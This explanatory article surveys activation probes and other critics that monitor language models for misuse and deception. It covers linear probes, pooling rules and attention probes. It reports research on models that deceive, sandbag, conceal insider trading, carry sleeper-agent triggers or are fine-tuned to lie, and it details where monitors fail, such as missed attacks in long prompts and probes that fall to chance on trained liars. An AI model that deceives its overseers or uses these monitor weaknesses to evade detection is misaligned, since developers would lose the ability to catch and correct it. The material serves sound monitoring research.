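# Critics that read a model's activations: linear probes, attention-pooled probes and reader models compared

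## What is a critic that reads a model's activations?

A large language model turns text into numbers, transforms those numbers in many steps, and turns the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. The intermediate numbers are its activations. A critic is a separately trained component that takes the activations of a model, called the target model, and returns a score or a verdict, such as how likely it is that a user wants help with a cyberattack or that the model's answer is deceptive. The target model's developer can use the score for monitoring, where a high score blocks a reply or sends the conversation to a check that uses more resources, or for training, where the score helps determine how the target model's weights change.

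Critics range from a single list of weights to a second language model that answers questions in prose. A larger critic can catch patterns that a smaller one misses because it can compute more. But it can also compute the answer itself, in which case a good score is little evidence of what the target model represents. Choosing a design largely means trading off these two effects.

### Activations and the residual stream

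The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token enters as a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ runs to several thousand in large models. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector: each adds its output to what is already there, and this running sum is the residual stream. The standard reference for this view of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, is by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, layer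 $\ell$ performs the update

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some rescaling steps. The residual stream at layer $\ell$ is therefore the original token vector plus everything that the layers up to that point have written.

For a text of $T$ tokens, each layer yields a $d \times T$ grid of numbers, with one column per token. A model with 80 layers that processes 1,000 tokens produces 80,000 of these columns, and most critics use only a small part of them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, chosen by comparing layers with cross-validation. A single column can hold information about far more than its own token, because attention has already brought in information from earlier in the text.

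### How a developer trains a critic

Training starts from labelled texts, say 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. The developer runs each text through the target model, whose weights stay frozen, and stores the activations at the chosen layer. The critic is then trained on pairs of an activation grid $X_i$ and its label $y_i$, not on the texts themselves.

The critic computes a number $f(X_i)$ from each grid, and a sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, squeezes that number (plus a learned constant $b$) into a value $p_i$ between 0 and 1. Gradient descent then adjusts the critic's parameters to minimise the cross-entropy

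$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big].$$

This loss is close to zero when every $p_i$ is near its label, and it grows without limit as any $p_i$ approaches the wrong label.

To turn the critic's score, a number between 0 and 1, into a decision, the developer chooses a threshold $\tau$ above which the critic flags the text. The developer chooses it on separate validation texts, since a threshold tuned on the training data would look better than it is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for critics that detect cyberattack requests to Google's models. The team picked the threshold with the lowest weighted error, giving false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on innocent security questions a weight of 2. These weights reflect a policy of almost never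 flagging ordinary users while tolerating some false alarms on people who ask, for example, how a famous breach worked. The team also drew its validation and test texts from different distributions, so that tuning the threshold on the validation texts would not also fit it to the test texts.

The labels need as much care as the fitting. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, and had GPT-4o write the training examples. In the early batches, a few words were enough to predict the label, so a critic could have scored well by learning the vocabulary. The team changed how it generated examples and discarded ambiguous ones. It also used a bag-of-words classifier, which takes into account only which words occur, to find and remove texts that could be classified by vocabulary alone.

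### Measuring the errors

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign texts that the critic flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful texts that it misses. Recall is the share of harmful texts that it catches, or one minus the FNR. All three depend on the threshold.

Suppose a critic gives four harmful texts the scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40. Ten benign texts get 0.95, 0.50, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. Moving the threshold changes the picture like this:

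| Flag scores above | Benign texts flagged | FPR | Harmful texts caught | Recall | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 3 of 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0 of 4 | 0% | 100% |

The area under the curve (AUC, also AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. The example has 40 such pairs, and the harmful text scores higher in 35 of them, so the AUC is 0.875. Even so, a threshold that allowed no false alarms would catch no harmful texts, because the highest-scoring text is benign. The other common measure, recall at a fixed FPR, is the share of harmful texts the critic catches when the threshold is set to give a chosen rate of false alarms. In practice this rate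 has to be low, because even at an FPR of 1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day raises 10,000 false alarms a day.

The gap between the two measures is large in practice. McKenzie and colleagues' preferred probe averaged an AUC above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test sets their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at 1% FPR. The best language-model classifier they tried caught 55%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a more extreme case with agents (models that act through tools), on a benchmark where instructions are planted to hijack them. One critic reached an AUC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. The sample is small, and Gao, who had required at least 40 positive cases in advance, labels the test insufficient, but the failure is the same kind as in the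 toy example.

Gao calculates that if a critic checks a harmless task ten times at 5% FPR, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, about 40%. Gao also calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent benign cases to certify with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps the false alarm rate under 5%. Those cases don't test whether the critic catches anything harmful.

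### One pipeline for most designs

Kramár and colleagues observed that most probes, the smaller critics, share a structure. A probe transforms the activation at each token, then scores the transformed vector, possibly several times with different learned weights (each set is a "head"). It aggregates the scores across tokens into one number and compares that number with the threshold. The simplest probe skips the transformation, multiplies each activation by one weight vector, and averages the results. More complex probes change one or more of these steps, and the same structure extends to critics that start from several layers or from sparse autoencoder features.

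| Design | Transforming each token's vector | Scoring | Aggregating over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | none | one weight vector | often a plain average |
| MLP probe | small neural network | final layer of that network | often a plain average |
| Attention probe | none, or a small network | one or more heads | average with learned weights that depend on the activations |
| Multi-layer probe | combines vectors from several layers | linear or non-linear | any |
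| Sparse autoencoder classifier | rewrites the vector as a few active features | usually linear | any |

A probe processes each token separately until it aggregates the scores. Any interaction between distant tokens must therefore either already be encoded in the activations by the target model's attention or enter through the probe's pooling rule. A critic can be made more expressive in its per-token readout or in its pooling rule, so a gain from better pooling doesn't show that the property needs a non-linear readout.

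Reader models have a different structure. In LatentQA, one of the methods that Barez and colleagues survey, a language model receives activations from the target model along with a question in plain words, and is trained on example answers to reply in words. The question can be chosen at run time, whereas a probe's labels fix its question during training, so a probe trained on cyberattacks can only answer about cyberattacks. A reader model also uses an entire language model, with its own knowledge of the world, to produce an answer from the activations.

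Some designs sit in between. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, attached small trainable matrices to the target model and switched them on only after the conversation ended. The modified model then answers a yes-or-no question about the conversation, using the internal states the unmodified model had already computed. The probability of "yes" is an ordinary score, so every error measure above applies to it.

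### Why not just read the text?

The simplest reason to use activations is that the target model already computes them when it answers, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. McKenzie and colleagues report that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than language-model monitors of similar accuracy.

A more ambitious reason to read activations is that they may contain information missing from the text. The standard example is a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024 instead of 2023. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for one in 2024. They recorded activations for pairs of short exchanges in which the model answers yes or no to whether it is doing something dangerous, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Projecting new activations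 onto that direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99, although the fitting examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation is that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

A frozen model's activations are a fixed function of its input, so, as Gao sets out, they add no information about anything one might want to predict once the full input is known. They can still make that information easier to use. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) had made a related point about image recognition by comparing a picture of a lion with a dump of its raw file. The dump contains more information, but only the picture is useful to someone who needs to recognize the lion and run. Only a text reader of unlimited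 power, able to simulate the target model in full, would gain nothing from the activations. In the sleeper agent's prompt, for example, the year is in plain view, but a text classifier cannot easily find out that this particular model treats it as a signal.

Oldfield and colleagues tested how much the particular computation matters. They gave models questions with two possible answers and a hint from the user, then trained critics to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Some critics used activations from the original run. Others used activations from the same model processing an altered transcript: a paraphrase, the same words packed into a single message, or the same conversation with an extra system prompt in front. On Qwen3-14B, the original activations gave an AUC of 0.96, the two verbatim versions 0.95, and the paraphrase 0.88. Across all settings,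 critics using the original activations beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. The advantage was often larger on examples where rewording the question changed the model's behaviour, as one would expect if the exact computation matters.

All of these critics still used activations, so the experiment measures how much the original run adds, not whether activations work better than text. Oldfield and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 that found no consistent gain over text-only predictors. The argument that activations save compute is therefore solid, but the argument that they reveal hidden knowledge has less evidence than its popularity suggests. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) also points out a practical drawback: an activation monitor depends on the geometry of one specific model version, whereas a text filter can move from one model to the next.

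### From thermometers to alarms

The method began as a diagnostic tool. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016, Alain and Bengio introduced their "probes", fitting a linear classifier at each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers placed throughout the model. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

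Many such studies on language followed, and then doubts about what they proved. Belinkov stressed that when a probe predicts a property well, the property is recoverable from the activations, but the model does not necessarily use it. This objection matters less for an alarm, since an operator who wants to catch harmful requests need not care whether the signal affects the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues accept probes for detection and triage for that reason, but warn against judging a model's safety from probe results. The work of Kramár and colleagues has since informed the misuse probes that Google runs on its public Gemini models.

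Alain and Bengio insisted that the measurement must never influence the model, so they blocked gradients from flowing from the probe into the network. A monitor follows this rule with respect to the weights, because it leaves them unchanged whatever it does with the output. Training against a critic's score breaks the rule because the measurement now affects the target model's weights, and activations that once revealed the property may stop doing so.

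## How does a linear probe on one layer work, and what does it miss?

A linear probe is the simplest critic in common use. It takes one activation vector $x$ from one layer, multiplies each of its $d$ numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and passes the total through the sigmoid:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b).$$

For a whole text, $x$ is usually either the activation at one chosen token or the average over many tokens, and this choice itself affects accuracy.

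The weight vector $w$ defines one direction in the $d$-dimensional activation space, and $w \cdot x$ measures how far $x$ lies along it. The threshold divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to $w$. Moving $x$ parallel to this boundary doesn't change the score, so the probe ignores all but one of the $d$ dimensions and can't capture a concept that no single direction represents. The probe's ranking of texts, and therefore its AUC, depends only on the direction, so a probe with a high AUC can still have a bad threshold.

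### Four ways to find the direction

Logistic regression fits $w$ and $b$ by minimising the cross-entropy on the labelled examples. Alain and Bengio pointed out that this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

A second method needs no optimisation. It averages the activations of each class and takes the difference of the two means, $w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, called this mass-mean probing. They also used a corrected ("whitened") version,

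$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-),$$

where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary around their own class mean. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936.

The fourth method compares the angles between a new activation $x$ and the two class means, or centroids, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, using the score $\cos(x, \mu^+) - \cos(x, \mu^-)$. This score is the dot product of $x$ with a fixed direction, divided by the length of $x$. The direction is the difference between the two centroids after each is scaled to length one. The method is close to the difference of means, but the length of $x$ does not affect the score.

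A two-dimensional example, adapted from Marks and Tegmark, shows how these methods can disagree. Suppose truth runs along the direction $(1,0)$ and an unrelated feature, such as the topic, runs along $(1,1)$. True statements lie at $(1,0) + f\,(1,1)$ and false ones at $(-1,0) + f\,(1,1)$, where $f$ takes the values $-2$, $0$ and $2$ in both classes.

| Statement | $f$ | Activation | Score along $(1,0)$ | Score along $(1,-1)$ |
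|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| True | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| True | 2 | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| False | −2 | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |
| False | 0 | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| False | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |

The class means are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so their difference points along the truth direction. Projecting activations onto this direction gives an AUC of only 0.78, because $f$ also moves them along it. Logistic regression without a penalty on the weights converges to the direction $(1,-1)$, 45 degrees away, which separates the classes perfectly. This works because the second coordinate contains only $f$, so subtracting it removes the contribution of $f$ to the first.

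In this example $\Sigma$ has no inverse, because all the variation within a class lies on one line. With real activations, $\Sigma$ also has no inverse whenever there are fewer examples than dimensions. The usual remedy is to add a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal, which gives $w_\lambda = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studies this family of directions, which runs from LDA to the plain difference of means. In the example, a very large $\lambda$ gives the direction $(1,0)$, $\lambda = 8/3$ gives $(2,-1)$, and a $\lambda$ close to zero gives $(1,-1)$.

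LDA and logistic regression agree in theory when both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that they nearly agree in practice on balanced tasks with well-separated classes, and predicts a larger mismatch on harder tasks.

Which direction is better depends on the texts the probe is used on. Cancelling $f$ helps on new texts in which $f$ varies as it did in training. If $f$ hardly varies in the new texts and other noise dominates, the tilt only weakens the signal, because the class means are 2 apart along the truth direction and 1.41 apart along the tilted one. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the whitened version on data like the training data and the plain difference in means elsewhere.

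They also tested whether the target model uses these directions, by adding each one to the activations of a false statement and checking whether the model then labelled it true. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on statements about cities, adding the logistic regression direction moved the model's answer 13% of the way toward its answer for a true statement. Adding the difference of means moved it 77%, although the two classified the test statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the figures were 55% for logistic regression and 58% for the difference of means. There is still reason to prefer the difference of means for changing the model's behaviour.

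### Why one direction and one layer might be enough

All four methods assume that the target model represents a concept by adding a varying amount of a fixed vector to the residual stream. If so, a dot product is enough to read the concept. Marks and Tegmark found good evidence for this with simple true and false statements. Probes trained only on comparisons between numbers, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", exceeded 95% accuracy on statements about the meaning of Spanish words, in both the 13B and 70B models.

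The same experiments show how a probe can find the wrong direction. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated along one axis, and their negations ("Paris is not in France") separated along the same axis in reverse. The two axes then became perpendicular, and in later layers they pointed the same way. Marks and Tegmark suggest that some layers represent something like "closely associated", which matches truth only in statements without "not". Training on statements together with their opposites improved generalization, because association can't predict the label in both.

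A developer therefore has to choose a layer deep enough for the model to have computed the concept. The standard procedure is to train a probe at each layer and keep the one that does best on held-out data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this usually selects a layer near the middle of a language model. But the procedure can mislead if the held-out examples are too similar to the training examples. For two deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B, it would have chosen layers 4 and 5 of 80. Von Klinski and colleagues instead used a separate set of role-played deceptions to choose layers 22 and 36.

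Once the layer is roughly right, other choices matter more than the exact layer. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Google's Gemma-2-9B, varying the layer, the facts in the training data, the tokens used and the instructions that told the model to be honest or deceptive. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC and the layer for 2.7%. The researchers compared only three layers, all well into the network, so the result may not hold for very early ones.

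### Learning from a handful of examples

A linear probe on activations of 5,000 numbers has 5,001 parameters. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that detect sabotage, used a small neural network with 256 hidden units, which would have about 1.3 million parameters on activations of this size. Fewer parameters leave less room to memorise chance patterns in the training set. But ten examples are still far too few to determine 5,001 parameters, and a linear probe can usually fit even random labels on that few. Developers therefore penalise large weights or use the difference of means, which requires estimating only two averages.

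Real misbehaviour may be rare, so it matters how few examples a probe needs. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on two tasks in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. Probes on Gemma-2-9B separated spam from ordinary mail in the Enron emails, and probes on Llama-3.3-70B detected dishonest answers in MASK, a benchmark that asks a model a neutral question to establish its belief, then pressures it to say something else. Both tasks used only examples that the target model had judged correctly. The number of positive examples (spam or dishonest answers) ranged from 1 to 150. Balanced training used an equal number of negatives, and imbalanced training used all the available negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK.

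The extra negatives helped most when positives were scarcest. The table shows how much better probes did with imbalanced training data than with balanced data, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUC. Recall is at a 1% false positive rate.

| Task | Gain with 1–10 positives (AUC / recall) | Gain with 50–150 positives (AUC / recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | +0.045 / +0.093 | 0.000 / +0.015 |
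| MASK honesty | +0.055 / +0.034 | +0.007 / +0.041 |
| SMS spam (probes trained on Enron) | +0.012 / −0.031 | −0.011 / −0.059 |

The two-dimensional example suggests why negative examples are useful. Suppose a developer has all three false statements but only one true one, at $(3,2)$. The difference of means is then $(4,2)$, which mixes truth with $f$. But the false statements alone show that activations vary along $(1,1)$ for reasons unrelated to truth. Correcting for that variation gives $(1,-1)$, the perfect separator, from a single positive example. The risk, shown in the last row of the table, is that the corrections a probe learns from one kind of ordinary text may not suit another.

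Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam. Doubling the positives with these emails raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling them with real ones. Increasing the positives ten or twenty times gave worse results, probably because the probes began to fit the style of the generated emails. Classifiers on sparse autoencoder features kept improving even at those high ratios, while linear probes gained moderately and then levelled off. Cosine probes got much worse, as expected, because they depend entirely on where the class means lie. Attention probes had a lower AUC than the others under imbalanced training, but often reached high recall when the classes were balanced.

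These results are encouraging for detecting rare misbehaviour, but spam is an easy concept for a modern language model. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that success on spam doesn't guarantee success on new and complex kinds of misalignment.

### Detecting strategic deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test on a harder concept, deception, using Llama-3.3-70B. As Natarajan and colleagues describe the method, each training example presented a simple factual statement as the model's own words, after one of two instructions: "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", or the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". Logistic regression then learned to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. To make the probe detect the intention to deceive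 instead of the falsehood, the training left out the last five tokens of each statement. It included "The blue whale is the", for example, but not the word that makes the sentence true or false.

The probe's direction was learned from statements about whales and similar topics, yet it did remarkably well when tested on much richer situations, including a model that conceals insider trading, a model that deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations ("sandbagging"), and role-played deception. Natarajan and colleagues give its AUC as above 0.96 on sets such as the first two. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the reported recall as at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate.

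Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe picked up spurious correlations and sometimes fired on completely honest responses, and that averaging its scores over a response introduced errors. The threshold was unstable, and a small change such as using a different layer could greatly alter the recall.

That last problem affected the headline recall figure. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce the figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The described method averages the scores within each harmless response and sets the threshold so that 1% of responses exceed it. The code instead pooled the token scores from all responses and took the 99th percentile, which gives long responses more influence. With the threshold set as described, recall on the role-playing set fell from 96% to 73.2%. Both thresholds used the same probe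 direction, so the AUC did not change.

### How far the early results held

The method has worked fairly well on lies that a prompt asks for. Cooney and colleagues tested it on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using trivia questions and 64 different prompts that induce lying. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing would score 0.5. The median was 0.84, and accuracy tended to be higher for more capable models.

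The probe's results have held up less well across different situations. Natarajan and colleagues applied the original instructions to Gemma-2-9B and tested the probe on ten deception datasets. The AUC ranged from 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie to 0.374 on one part of MASK, which is worse than guessing. On sandbagging it was 0.518. In one case the model, playing a Boeing spokesperson, truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

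The linear form did not limit these probes. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So in each of those nine, some direction separated honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly, though perhaps by using cues peculiar to that dataset, and the general-purpose direction missed it. Instruction pairs written for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.797 when the best pair was picked for each dataset. That figure is optimistic because the pairs were picked using the test results. The best single pair, chosen in advance, reached 0.721.

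Von Klinski and colleagues looked for cues that mislead such probes. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them truthful ones from an ordinary assistant and half falsehoods from personas such as a flat-earther. At first the truthful and false answers came after different system prompts, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. Then both kinds came after the same persona prompt. Another test separated truth from obedience by using sums where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and a wrong answer followed it. The AUCs below are for linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

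| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories with honest or deceptive characters (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements, plain and negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Similar statements, plus answers to "always answer incorrectly" | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

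The first three probes had largely learned to associate truth with doing as instructed. The last probe is von Klinski and colleagues' own, and its training data removes that shortcut by including examples in which the true answer disobeys the instruction. Its gain on personas is more informative than its perfect score on the obedience test, which is unsurprising because the training data targeted exactly that confusion. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's false answers as lies even when it is playing a flat-earther, because they contradict what the default assistant would say and can mislead a user just the same. One can object that such a model isn't lying and that a probe for deceptive intent shouldn't flag it.

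Other work from 2026 also suggests that training data affects how well probes generalise. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes on Gemma 3 models failed when the style of the text changed, and that training on more varied styles restored the AUC to about 0.98 on styles the probes had never seen. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports better transfer between datasets when the probe uses only the few dimensions along which activations differ most between personas. Even a perfect score can be weak evidence that a probe detects lying. In *Rift* (2026), a probe on a small model had an AUC of 1.000 when trained on lies about geography and tested on lies about science or history. But each field had only 12 facts, and according to the paper, the probe may have detected the template that produced the lies.

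Better data has not yet solved the case that matters most for safety, a model that has learned to lie through training. Cooney and colleagues built 13 such models from Qwen 3.5 and 3.6. One type treats the user as female and says so in its private reasoning, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. On these models, the median balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to guessing. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in accuracy came from a threshold that no longer fitted.

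The fine-tuning was not the only cause, because the same probe still scored only 0.50 when a prompt instead of training produced the gender models' behaviour. Cooney and colleagues' own linear probe uses a follow-up question, "did you lie?", after each answer and reads the activation at the model's yes or no. It scored 0.85 on the prompted gender models, but its median on the trained models was 0.65.

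## How should a probe combine the evidence from many tokens?

Cooney and colleagues' probe reads a single activation, at the token where the model answers yes or no. Most texts have no such obvious token to read. A harmful request may take up one line of a long conversation, and the probe then needs a pooling rule to turn thousands of vectors into one score. On some tasks the choice of rule hardly matters, but on very long prompts one rule has missed 88% of attacks and another only 3%.

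Let $x_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens, $s_t = w \cdot x_t$ the score of that token, and $f$ the pooled score. The probe flags the text if $f$ is above 0. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains ten consecutive harmful tokens that score +6, while the other 990 score −1. A useful pooling rule should flag this text, even if the same ten tokens are among 99,990 benign ones instead. It should not flag a harmless text of 1,000 tokens in which one token scores +6 and the rest score −1.

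### Reading a single token

The simplest rule uses only the last token:

$$f_{\text{last}} = s_T.$$

This can work because the target model's attention lets the last token draw on everything before it. In the example, the score is −1 and the probe misses the harmful passage, unless that passage comes at the end of the text.

Probing a single token works well when the developer knows where the model combines the relevant information. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activation just before the final answer to predict whether Qwen3-8B would answer competition maths problems correctly. On competitions absent from the training data, the probes reached an AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best alternative, which used the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. For a version of the model with extra training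 in stating its confidence, the figures were 0.929 and 0.865.

In other settings, the last token can be a bad choice. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates test questions from ordinary conversations. They computed it as a difference of means from 16 pairs of short prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and then scored the last token of new prompts. In Nemotron3-49B, the AUC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance in all later ones. When they averaged the scores over all tokens, the middle layers also separated the two kinds of prompt, because the difference was present in earlier tokens.

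It is less clear what that difference was. The test questions came from the honesty benchmark MASK and the conversations from WildChat, a collection of real user chats, so the two sets differ in topic and style. An average over every token may pick up those differences. The control with random directions shows that the result depends on which direction is used, but it doesn't rule out topic as the cue.

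Sarfati and colleagues say pooling generally helps because each activation holds only compressed and filtered information about earlier tokens, so combining activations can recover information that no single position keeps.

### Averages, maxima and windows

Mean pooling gives every token the same weight:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t.$$

For a linear probe, the mean of the token scores equals the score of the average activation, so the developer can store one vector per text. In the example, the mean is $(60 - 990)/1000 = -0.93$, and the probe misses the passage. The mean works well for properties that run through a whole text, such as its topic, but poorly when only a few tokens are decisive, because every benign token lowers the score.

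Max pooling takes the highest score:

$$f_{\max} = \max_t s_t.$$

The maximum is +6 for the harmful passage however long the text is, but it is also +6 for the stray token. Longer texts are more likely to contain a stray token. Suppose one benign token in 10,000 scores above 0, independently of the others. A benign text of 1,000 tokens then has a 9.5% chance of raising a false alarm, and one of 100,000 tokens is almost certain to. Real tokens aren't independent, so the figures would differ, but adding tokens can't lower the maximum.

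Softmax pooling lies between the two. It weights each token by the exponential of its own score, divided by a constant $\phi$ called the temperature:

$$f_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\sum_t e^{s_t/\phi}\, s_t}{\sum_t e^{s_t/\phi}}.$$

A very high temperature gives the mean and a very low one gives the maximum. At $\phi = 1$, the rule correctly flags the passage in 1,000 tokens, with a score of +5.4, but it also flags the stray token (+2.7) and misses the passage in 100,000 tokens (−0.3). At $\phi = 5$, the value that McKenzie and colleagues used, the score for the original text is −0.72. A trained probe can partly compensate, since larger weights in $w$ have the same effect as a lower temperature.

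The remaining simple rules use the fact that real evidence tends to cover several neighbouring tokens. An exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a running score in which older tokens count for less and less:

$$E_0 = 0, \qquad E_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}, \qquad f_{\text{EMA}} = \max_t E_t.$$

Kramár and colleagues credit this rule to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which proposed it to improve probes on long texts. The probe is trained with mean pooling, and the moving average replaces the mean only when the probe is in use. At the usual setting, $\alpha = 0.5$, each token counts half as much as the one after it. Ten harmful tokens raise the average from −1 to $6 - 7/2^{10} = 5.99$, but a single stray token raises it to 2.5. A slower average, with $\alpha = 0.1$, would reach 3.6 after the ten tokens and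 −0.3 after the stray one. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), also found that smoothing the scores was crucial to how well its linear probes performed.

The maximum of rolling means averages the scores in every window of $m$ consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

$$f_{\text{roll}} = \max_{t \geq m}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} s_j.$$

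With ten-token windows, the harmful passage fills one window and scores +6, however long the text is. The stray token shares its window with nine benign ones, which gives $(6-9)/10 = -0.3$. With the 40-token windows that McKenzie and colleagues used, the passage would score only +0.75, because it would share its window with 30 benign tokens. If the ten harmful tokens were a hundred tokens apart, a ten-token window would contain at most one of them, and the text would score −0.3, the same as the harmless text.

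### Weights that the probe learns

All the rules so far fix the weighting in advance or derive it from the scores themselves. An attention probe learns it. Alongside the vector that scores each token, it trains a second vector $q$, the query, which gives each token an attention score $a_t = q \cdot x_t$. The pooled score is

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\sum_t e^{a_t}\, s_t}{\sum_t e^{a_t}}.$$

Softmax pooling is the special case in which $a_t = s_t/\phi$. Separating the two scores allows a token to have a large influence even when it is not alarming, such as a word that makes a request innocent. In one case that McKenzie and colleagues examined, however, the most alarming word had a high score, but most of the attention went to harmless-looking words and the probe wrongly classified the request as low-stakes.

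Suppose that each harmful token in the example has an attention score of 4 and every other token 0. A harmful token then weighs $e^4 \approx 54.6$ times as much as a benign one, and the pooled score is

$$\frac{10 \cdot 54.6 \cdot 6 - 990}{10 \cdot 54.6 + 990} \approx +1.5.$$

With the same passage in a text of 100,000 tokens, the probe's score is −0.96. The weights are much better than equal ones, but the benign tokens still outweigh the harmful ones because there are so many more of them. The score falls to zero at about 3,300 tokens. To keep it above zero in this example, the attention score of a harmful token must exceed ln(N/60), where N is the number of benign tokens. This threshold is 2.8 for the original text, 7.4 for 100,000 tokens and 9.7 for a million. Training only on short texts does little to make a probe separate the attention scores of harmful and benign tokens that widely.

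An attention probe can have several heads, each with its own query and scoring vector, and add up their outputs. Different heads can then detect different kinds of evidence. Shabalin and Belrose of the research group EleutherAI describe such a design in their 2025 post *attention probes*. Each head computes one attention score per token, whereas attention inside a language model computes one for each pair of tokens. The design also adds a learned term that depends on the token's position. McKenzie and colleagues' probe is the version with one head and no position term.

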